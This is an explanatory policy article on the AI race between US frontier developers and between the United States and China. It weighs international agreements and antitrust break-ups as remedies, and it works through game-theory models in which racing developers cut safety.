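# International cooperation and breaking up technology monopolies as responses to an AI arms race: the case for and against

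## The race and the two proposed remedies

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) for fear that a rival will get there first. Politicians and journalists often call the present one an arms race. Strictly, that means states building up military capability in response to each other, and scholars dispute whether the term fits AI. People who think the race is dangerous have proposed two remedies. One is a set of agreements between states, above all between the United States and China. The other is to use antitrust law against the companies that dominate AI. Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, prohibits monopolisation, harmful mergers and collusion between competitors. Some people want both remedies, hoping that governments would then put public benefit ahead of winning.

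### Who builds the models, and with what

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal parameters to fit its data. Soon after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* named OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as the leaders of the field. In China, the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* singles out Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some developers keep their trained parameters secret and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model.

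Universities once did much of this work. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) reports that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Much of the reason is compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, free of any need to earn a return. As training costs rose, it adopted a "capped-profit" structure, saying it had to invest more in compute and talent.

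Few firms can supply compute. Sitaraman divides the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, where the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the photolithography machines that chipmaking needs, Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing and Nvidia dominates design. The next is the cloud, the data centres that rent out processing power, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google share the market. The top two layers, which he considers more competitive, are the models and the applications that run on them, such as ChatGPT.

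Critics of monopoly object that the layers are no longer separate. Google owns a cloud and also trains frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested in the laboratories that train them. Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, describes how Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which in return committed to using Amazon's cloud and chips and gave Amazon's engineers privileged access to its models. Microsoft had made a similar $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, points out that the cloud companies invest in the laboratories and then book the laboratories' spending on cloud services as revenue, so some of the money returns to them. The stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

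Compute alone does not determine who leads the race. Early in 2025, DeepSeek surprised the American companies with a model that, according to Sitaraman, matched or beat theirs with a fraction of the resources.

### What a government can do to a company

A government that dislikes how these companies behave can regulate them, sue them under antitrust law, or own them.

Regulation sets rules for a class of firms without changing who owns them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires risk assessment, human oversight and transparency. Other rules govern access to a service. Sitaraman proposes drawing on the American law of networks and utilities to require infrastructure operators to serve every customer on equal terms and make it easy to switch to a competitor.

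Antitrust works case by case, against a particular firm or merger. When the government wins, a court may impose a conduct remedy, which changes how the company behaves without splitting it, for example by making it share data. Or it may order a break-up, also called a structural remedy, which forces the company to split or to sell a business. A legislature can also impose a break-up. For AI, Von Thun suggests separating the ownership of cloud infrastructure from the ownership of models, and Sharma wants regulators to make the cloud companies unwind their stakes in the laboratories. American enforcers have had mixed results against the largest technology firms. In January 2026 Chesterman counted pending federal cases against Google, Apple and Amazon, and unsuccessful ones against Microsoft and Meta.

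Public ownership of AI companies has moved quickly from the fringe of American politics to the mainstream. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill that would put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and estimated that it could pay every American an annual dividend of $1,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he liked the principle but could not accept the percentage, Euronews (2026) reported. Altman suggested 5%, according to Tom's Hardware. Even David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and an opponent of the bill, acknowledged that the idea appeals to some conservatives, according to Fortune (2026). The federal government set a partial precedent in August 2025 when it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, but it did so under the CHIPS Act. A stake in the AI laboratories would probably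 need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

A state can also nationalize an entire company. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Chesterman's historical example is the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India until Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. A milder option is for the government to build its own services alongside the private firms, such as a public cloud, so that ministries need not depend on three suppliers.

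### Two races

Two contests go by the name of "the AI race", and people slide from one to the other without noticing.

The corporate race is between frontier AI developers, and it is fiercest between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes them competing for staff, customers, technical supremacy and, lately, stock-market listings at valuations above $1 trillion. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared what companies like Google would do with AI. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they thought the technology needed a more responsible steward. Schneier and Sanders say that market incentives captured first OpenAI and then Anthropic.

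In the interstate race, the United States and China compete for military strength, economic weight and influence over everyone else's technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". Compute matters in this race too, because Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* attributes part of the American lead to those controls.

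The US and Chinese governments are still talking despite their rivalry. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would keep competing while opening a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for the most advanced AI, with a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Within days the United States had tightened its technology controls again, and then Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

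The race between companies and the race between countries intensify each other. A company that wants light regulation at home can argue that strict rules would help its foreign rivals. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", one of several similar statements quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Governments that accept the argument come to treat such firms as national champions, large domestic companies that a government protects because they compete with foreign rivals. A state that believes it is in a race will also give its companies money, land and electricity to help them move faster.

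The distinction matters because the remedies act on different races. An American court can split an American company, but that would not slow a laboratory in Hangzhou. An agreement between the United States and China binds the two governments, and it constrains OpenAI and Anthropic only if the United States turns it into rules they must obey. A pacing agreement, a commitment among frontier developers or states to slow AI development until safety work catches up, could act on either race, depending on who signs it.

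### Two senses of "public good"

Supporters of the remedies say they want AI to serve the public good. Public-good AI is AI that people build, fund or govern for broad public benefit. One example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained and released openly. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* praises the coalition behind Apertus as a new kind of international cooperation.

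Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident fits this definition. If a developer refrains from releasing a dangerous model, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments did nothing to help, and one person's safety does not reduce another's. Economists expect public goods to be undersupplied because each party would rather have the others provide them.

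Public-good AI is not always a public good in the economist's sense. For example, a hospital might run an excellent diagnostic system for its patients but require a login. The system would be public-good AI, but it would not be a public good because the hospital decides who can use it.

### The combined argument

The case for using both remedies supposes that a government joins the race because it fears a foreign rival and because its own largest companies press it to. Without that fear and pressure, the government would be free to ask what AI should be for. The argument has five premises.

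1. Racing pushes AI development away from safety and public benefit. A developer that pauses to test its model, or that works on something useful and unprofitable, gives its rivals time. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes a broader complaint, that companies are in a "race to replace" people in their jobs and in decision-making.

2. Governments can be pushed to choose differently. Voters, unions, legislators and other states would do the pushing. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, 69% preferred preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly, against 16% who thought concentration natural and no reason for antitrust. The institute campaigns on this side of the question and offered respondents a choice between two ready-made statements, so the figure shows that the idea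 is attractive and says little about how many people would vote on it.

3. International agreements can remove the fear of falling behind. If each side can see that the other has slowed, neither loses by slowing. This needs verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It also has to overcome the problem of relative gains, the worry that an agreement benefits both sides but benefits the rival more. Fear alone may be enough to start a race: *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold.

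4. Break-ups can remove the corporate power that steers governments. Von Thun's version is that AI giants convert their economic weight into influence over the rules, so that regulation works better once somebody has cut them down to size. Smaller companies, on this view, would have less to lobby with, and governments would depend less on any one of them.

5. The two remedies can work together and in time. "Together" means that neither undoes the other. Frontier developers that want to slow down jointly may ask for an antitrust waiver, government permission for competitors to cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and an antimonopoly lawyer will suspect a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for such an exemption a ruse. "In time" means before the harm becomes irreversible or one side's lead becomes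 permanent, which is a demanding condition for remedies that go through courts and summits.

Few of the argument's defenders make all of it. Antimonopoly scholars such as Sitaraman make the case against concentration, while safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and public-interest groups such as Public Citizen, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes both AI monopolies and unsafe superintelligence. Opponents include national-security commentators who think the United States has to stay ahead of China, and think tanks such as the Cato Institute (2026), which criticizes public stakes in AI companies as a means of state control. Some officials, including Trump, reject international limits outright. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation to restrain the technology,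 according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

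## Whether AI development is an arms race

AI development is an arms race in the strict sense only if states are building up military capability in response to each other. Most scholars also require the build-up to be unusually fast, since armies modernise routinely even when there is no arms race.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race partly by how fast military spending grows. Spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year in real terms. In an arms race, he held, it grows by more than 10% a year, sometimes by 20 to 25%, in two or more countries at once, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thought the United States and China arguably met its preliminary conditions, as rivals of comparable strength whose defence policies depend heavily on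 each other, but did not meet its threshold for spending growth. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1%.

Those estimates cover only the United States, and they depend on what one counts as AI. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But the threshold applies to total military spending, and a small item can grow very fast without changing the total much.

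It is also unclear how much of the growth was a response to China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies won large defence contracts in the same period. If their lobbying raised the budget, Wallace would have called that a domestic cause.

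Defence budgets may be the wrong thing to measure, however. Scharre compares AI to electricity, which has uses everywhere, and most investment in AI is private. He argued in 2021 that counting private investment would make the total larger but the word "arms" less apt, because companies put little of it into weapons. That argument has since weakened. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, records that AI developers have moved towards the military. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models to the American government for national security that November, and Google lifted its ban on weapons and surveillance uses in February 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for "military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute. A model that a company trained for office work can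 now reach the armed forces quickly.

Military use of AI is growing, but most of the build-up is commercial, and the companies did not train their models for military use. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, observes that profit drives the leading developers and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success.

### Other names for the competition

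If the competition between the United States and China is not an arms race, it may be an innovation race, in which countries compete to invent or adopt a technology first. Scharre thinks this may well be happening, and cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7%. Europe's economic lead later became a military one. On this view, a country gains more in the long run by spreading AI through its factories and hospitals than by putting it into weapons. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the United States leads in highly cited research and China leads in applications, including over 70% of the world's AI patent filings.

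An innovation race need not have a finish line, and much of the disagreement about AI is about whether this one does. Some strategists expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead its rivals could never overcome. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to race. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disagrees. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

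Scharre prefers to call military competition in AI a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, as Robert Jervis described it in 1978, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a fight. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped spur Germany to develop and use chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

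Scharre thinks the same could happen with the speed of decisions. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked what the United States should do if its enemies let machines make decisions faster than humans can, even if those decisions were worse. The obvious answer is to automate too. The enemy then automates further, until commanders on both sides can no longer stop what they have started. This can happen without spending growing by 10% a year, so a security dilemma can be dangerous without meeting any of Wallace's tests.

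The security dilemma also describes the dispute over chips. The United States restricts exports to protect its lead, and China looks for leverage in return. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the result a snowball effect.

### What the two governments say they want

American officials have openly treated AI development as a race. Trump's executive order of January 2025 set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The year before, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Hegseth ordering AI into military systems because "speed wins". Hegseth added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment,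 meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users' goals. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, found that President Biden's senior officials also privately weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first.

These officials do not all mean the same thing by winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory, which requires guarding the best systems closely, from economic victory, which is more like a race to secure oil. As Trump's AI czar, David Sacks took the economic view, saying that America wins if the world runs on its technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The administration has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes as a sign that the administration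 has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

China's most ambitious official text on AI is the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Later documents are more practical. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It covers the use of AI across industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains a cautious commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state's economic planners, writing in the *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Xi Jinping calls such technologies "new productive forces" and expects them to sustain high economic growth, as Williams (2025) explains in *The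 Washington Quarterly*.

This is better evidence than an American official's opinion of what Beijing wants, but it has limits. Transformer's article relies on a paper that its author wrote with leading critics of the race story, and the article's readings of the Chinese texts favour their case. A government also would not announce a secret weapons programme in a Five-Year Plan. Beijing's actions are stronger evidence. It has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state effort to build AGI would need. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo goes further, claiming that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Outsiders can hardly check such a sweeping claim about a secretive state. In a sign of change, NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

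### How companies use the frame

The Chinese documents give little support to the idea of a race to AGI, so critics ask who benefits from it. The AI Now Institute says the American industry does. It traces the arms-race argument through the campaigns against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. More recently, it argues, companies have used the same argument to win subsidies and direct investment as well as to avoid rules.

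Transformer describes three more cases in which AI companies or their investors cited competition with China to argue for policies or funding they wanted. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, and a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017 Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. He told them that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one of the officials later concluded was a sales pitch.

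Glickman, Kak and Myers West explain that the arms-race argument works so well because, once people accept it, any restraint on a company looks unpatriotic, like trying to block the Apollo programme. The argument is especially useful against antitrust enforcement because it presents a company's size, which enforcers object to, as a national asset.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of rhetoric about one. Ó hÉigeartaigh is much blunter in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he concludes that the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument and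 locates the real race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States.

The critics are persuasive about the motives for calling AI development an arms race, but those motives do not settle whether the claim is true. Arms manufacturers had reason to exaggerate the Soviet threat, but the Soviet Union did have missiles. Transformer concedes that some people who describe AI development as a race sincerely believe it is one.

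Technology companies do not control the arms-race narrative. It led directly to export controls, which have cost Nvidia and Oracle sales in China, a huge market. Nvidia calls the controls misguided, while Anthropic wants them tighter. If the industry had simply invented the race for profit, it would probably not have included a ban on selling to one of its largest customers. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, give more weight to the state. They find that officials and policy commentators treat AI as a security matter because the same innovations have civilian and military uses. It seems more likely that companies amplify and exploit a fear that officials hold for their own reasons.

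### Whether talk of a race could cause one

Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns of the same thing. The claim can be roughly tested. If talk of a race caused the race, the talk should come before the build-up, and commercial motives alone should not explain the build-up. The rival should also change course in response to the talk, and the build-up should ease when the talk does.

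Events in Washington partly fit the idea that talk of an arms race comes before the policy. Beijing moved first, since American alarm began in 2017, after China announced its AI plan. But that plan aimed to lead an industry, and Americans soon described it as closer to a bid for supremacy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022, and one of the officials behind them had worked for the commission.

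Among the companies, rivalry largely came before the talk of an arms race. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google in 2015, before Washington was worried about China. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, says the laboratories' public messages shifted from shared benefit to zero-sum rivalry over the previous two years, when they were already competing hard. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but he has since argued for winning it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed, as an example of race talk leading to infrastructure. The talk probably helped the project politically, but companies that sell computing power want data centres anyway, so Stargate does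 not show that the talk caused the spending.

China's response is the most important test and the least conclusive. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American chip restrictions are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have held it back. This is evidence that China reacts to what the United States does. It is weaker evidence that China reacts to what Americans say, and weaker still that it has begun racing to AGI, because any country that lost access to foreign chips would try to make its own. The best evidence about the effect of talk is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.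 One remark proves little, but it describes how talk of a race in one country could help cause one, by weakening the people who argue for caution in the other.

Nobody has been able to run the last test, because talk of a race has not eased. In September 2026 Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Conclusions about each race

"Arms race" is so far the wrong name for the AI competition between the United States and China, because military spending on AI is too small and most of the build-up is commercial. US officials say their country is in an AI race with China. China certainly wants to lead in AI, but its public documents and its handling of compute do not show that it is racing to AGI. "Security dilemma" describes the situation better, and such a dilemma can be dangerous even if neither country intends harm. This view would need to change if Beijing began to pool compute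 under state control, or if both governments adopted the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, secrecy has not yet reached that level.

The race between companies is much easier to establish, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have reason to fear that the others will develop more powerful AI first. It is not an arms race, because companies are not states, and it does not depend on China. If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI would lose its best argument against regulation, but it would still have to compete with Anthropic.

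## Why racing makes developers cut safety

Racing makes developers careless only if precautions slow them down and finishing late puts them at a disadvantage. Both are at least partly true in AI. Safety research and testing take up chips and staff that could otherwise train the next model, and a developer that finds a fault close to release has to choose between fixing it and releasing on time. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain how sensible developers in this position can end up taking risks that none of them would take without competitors.

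### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose developers A and B each choose either to be careful, finishing their safety work before release, or to race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and for most purposes only their ranking matters.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or be careful, and a higher number is a better outcome. If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. B's payoffs are the same. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when both could have got 3 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and according to *Against racing to AGI*, people who want their country to race see the pace of AI development this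 way. The paper argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it adds so much risk and makes the rival so much more likely to race.

If that objection is right, the payoffs are different. Suppose a developer that races against a careful rival still wins the prize, but risks a disaster that would harm it too. Then both developers do best when both are careful.

| | B is careful | B races |
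|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. If both are careful or both race, neither gains by being the only one to change. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. With these payoffs, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

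The two games call for different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone does little, because each side gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep it. The agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would be enough, provided that somebody can detect racing, for example through inspections, and impose the penalty. In the assurance game, nobody wants to break an agreement that everyone else is keeping, so the main task is to convince each side that the other will keep it. Inspections help here too, by reassuring both sides. Many arguments about whether rivals can cooperate on AI are about which payoff table is correct.

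### A model of the race

In these tables a developer is either careful or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which safety varies by degree and some teams can be more capable than others. Most later papers that model AI races build on this model or dispute it.

In a simple model of the race, each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

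A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, suppose the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options.

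- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. Because it starts D behind, it has to cut its safety to just under s − D. It then wins and expects almost s − D.

The follower is content to lose as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. So D/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake. The leader has no reason to go lower, since that would only increase its risk of disaster. If D is at least e, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his colleagues give the same formula, with a one-sentence explanation instead of the algebra.

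If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses safety of 0.2 at e = 1, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.5 it chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%.

The teams can reach this point by small steps. Suppose e is 0.5 and both teams begin completely safe. The leader is certain to win, and the follower expects a payoff of 0.5. But if the follower cut its safety to just under 0.8, it would win and expect nearly 0.8. The leader therefore cuts its safety slightly to stay in front, the follower cuts further, and so on. They stop when the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, because the follower then expects 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. The leader still wins, so the race has only raised the chance of disaster.

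If the capabilities of n teams are each independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader's expected lead over the second-placed team is 1/(n + 1). That is a third for two teams, a quarter for three and a sixth for five. To see why, consider n + 1 points placed at random on a circle of circumference 1. They divide the circle into n + 1 arcs, which by symmetry all have the same average length, 1/(n + 1). Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line from 0 to 1. The other n points are the teams' capabilities, and one of the arcs is the gap between the top two.

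At e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so its average safety is also 1/(n + 1). The average chance of disaster is therefore two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five, which agrees with the formula in the paper. These figures come from a hypothetical model and are not forecasts, but they show that racing hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected value before it knows whether it is ahead. With two teams and e = 1, this is one sixth for each team if they race and one half if both are completely safe, so an agreement on complete safety would triple it if made early enough.

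### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his colleagues worked out the danger for three states of knowledge. Either no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, or each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. With capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
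|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every case here, which matters for anyone who wants to break up a frontier developer. When the teams' capabilities are public knowledge, this happens because a crowded field leaves the leader with a smaller lead to give up for safety.

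However, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities run from 0 to 5 while safety still runs from 0 to 1, the chance at e = 0.5 is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. Once each team knows its own capability, revealing everyone else's can reduce or increase the danger. At e = 0.5 in the table it helps, since a leader that can see it is well ahead can be more careful. If capabilities run from 0 to 5, it raises the chance of disaster for two teams from 3% to about 10%. A disaster requires every team to be weak when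 capabilities are private, but only requires the top two to be close when they are public.

### Later models

The advice to keep rivals ignorant is based on the assumptions that the highest score always wins and that each team chooses only once. Later researchers have dropped both assumptions.

In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager keep the three states of knowledge but let the weaker performer sometimes win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Learning about a rival can make a race safer, because a state that finds it is far behind may give up, or more dangerous, because states that find they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, except in very decisive races. The 2013 model is the most decisive case possible, because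 the better score always wins.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that teams choose only once. Its two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits for good. Secrecy is dangerous in this setting because a firm that can hide its newest model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a tacit truce more attractive. Information that would have started a race among the teams of 2013 helps these firms avoid one, because they can respond to what they learn.

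The size of the risk decides which game the firms are playing.

- If the risk is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone, and lasting joint restraint is not. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma.
- If the risk is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- If the risk is high, racing stops being an equilibrium, and restraint remains one.

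Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint. But firms count only their own lost profits, so they would race despite a risk that seems low to them, even if it were far more than the public would accept. When the risk is high enough, firms face an assurance game, in which each wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) warns that if they cannot observe each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the other will stop first.

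In the 2013 model, a large lead also looks safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe qualify this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states deciding whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind will cut corners to win, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it.

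*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the worry that developers who fall behind will cut safety. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to the opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Company boards may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, but the result is evidence that the mechanism does not require the perfectly rational players assumed in the theory.

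*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. It models three laboratories competing during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share of compute that each may spend on improving its models, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

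Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. The contrast between the two outcomes is more useful than either number, and so is his account of why laboratories move so fast. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and each wants the prize for arriving first. The share of the extra risk that the prize explains depends on the size of the risk and on the order in which he removes these two incentives from the model. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%. These results partly reflect his assumption that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. He set how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize so that the model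 would produce that figure.

In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the baseline, cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. A limit on speed reduces the risk far more. If one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. Laboratories also race harder when there are more of them. If they all published their technical discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and only in part, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

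### What the models leave out

In all these models, a developer that cuts safety and avoids disaster usually keeps its winnings, but real developers also have to worry about customers, courts and regulators.

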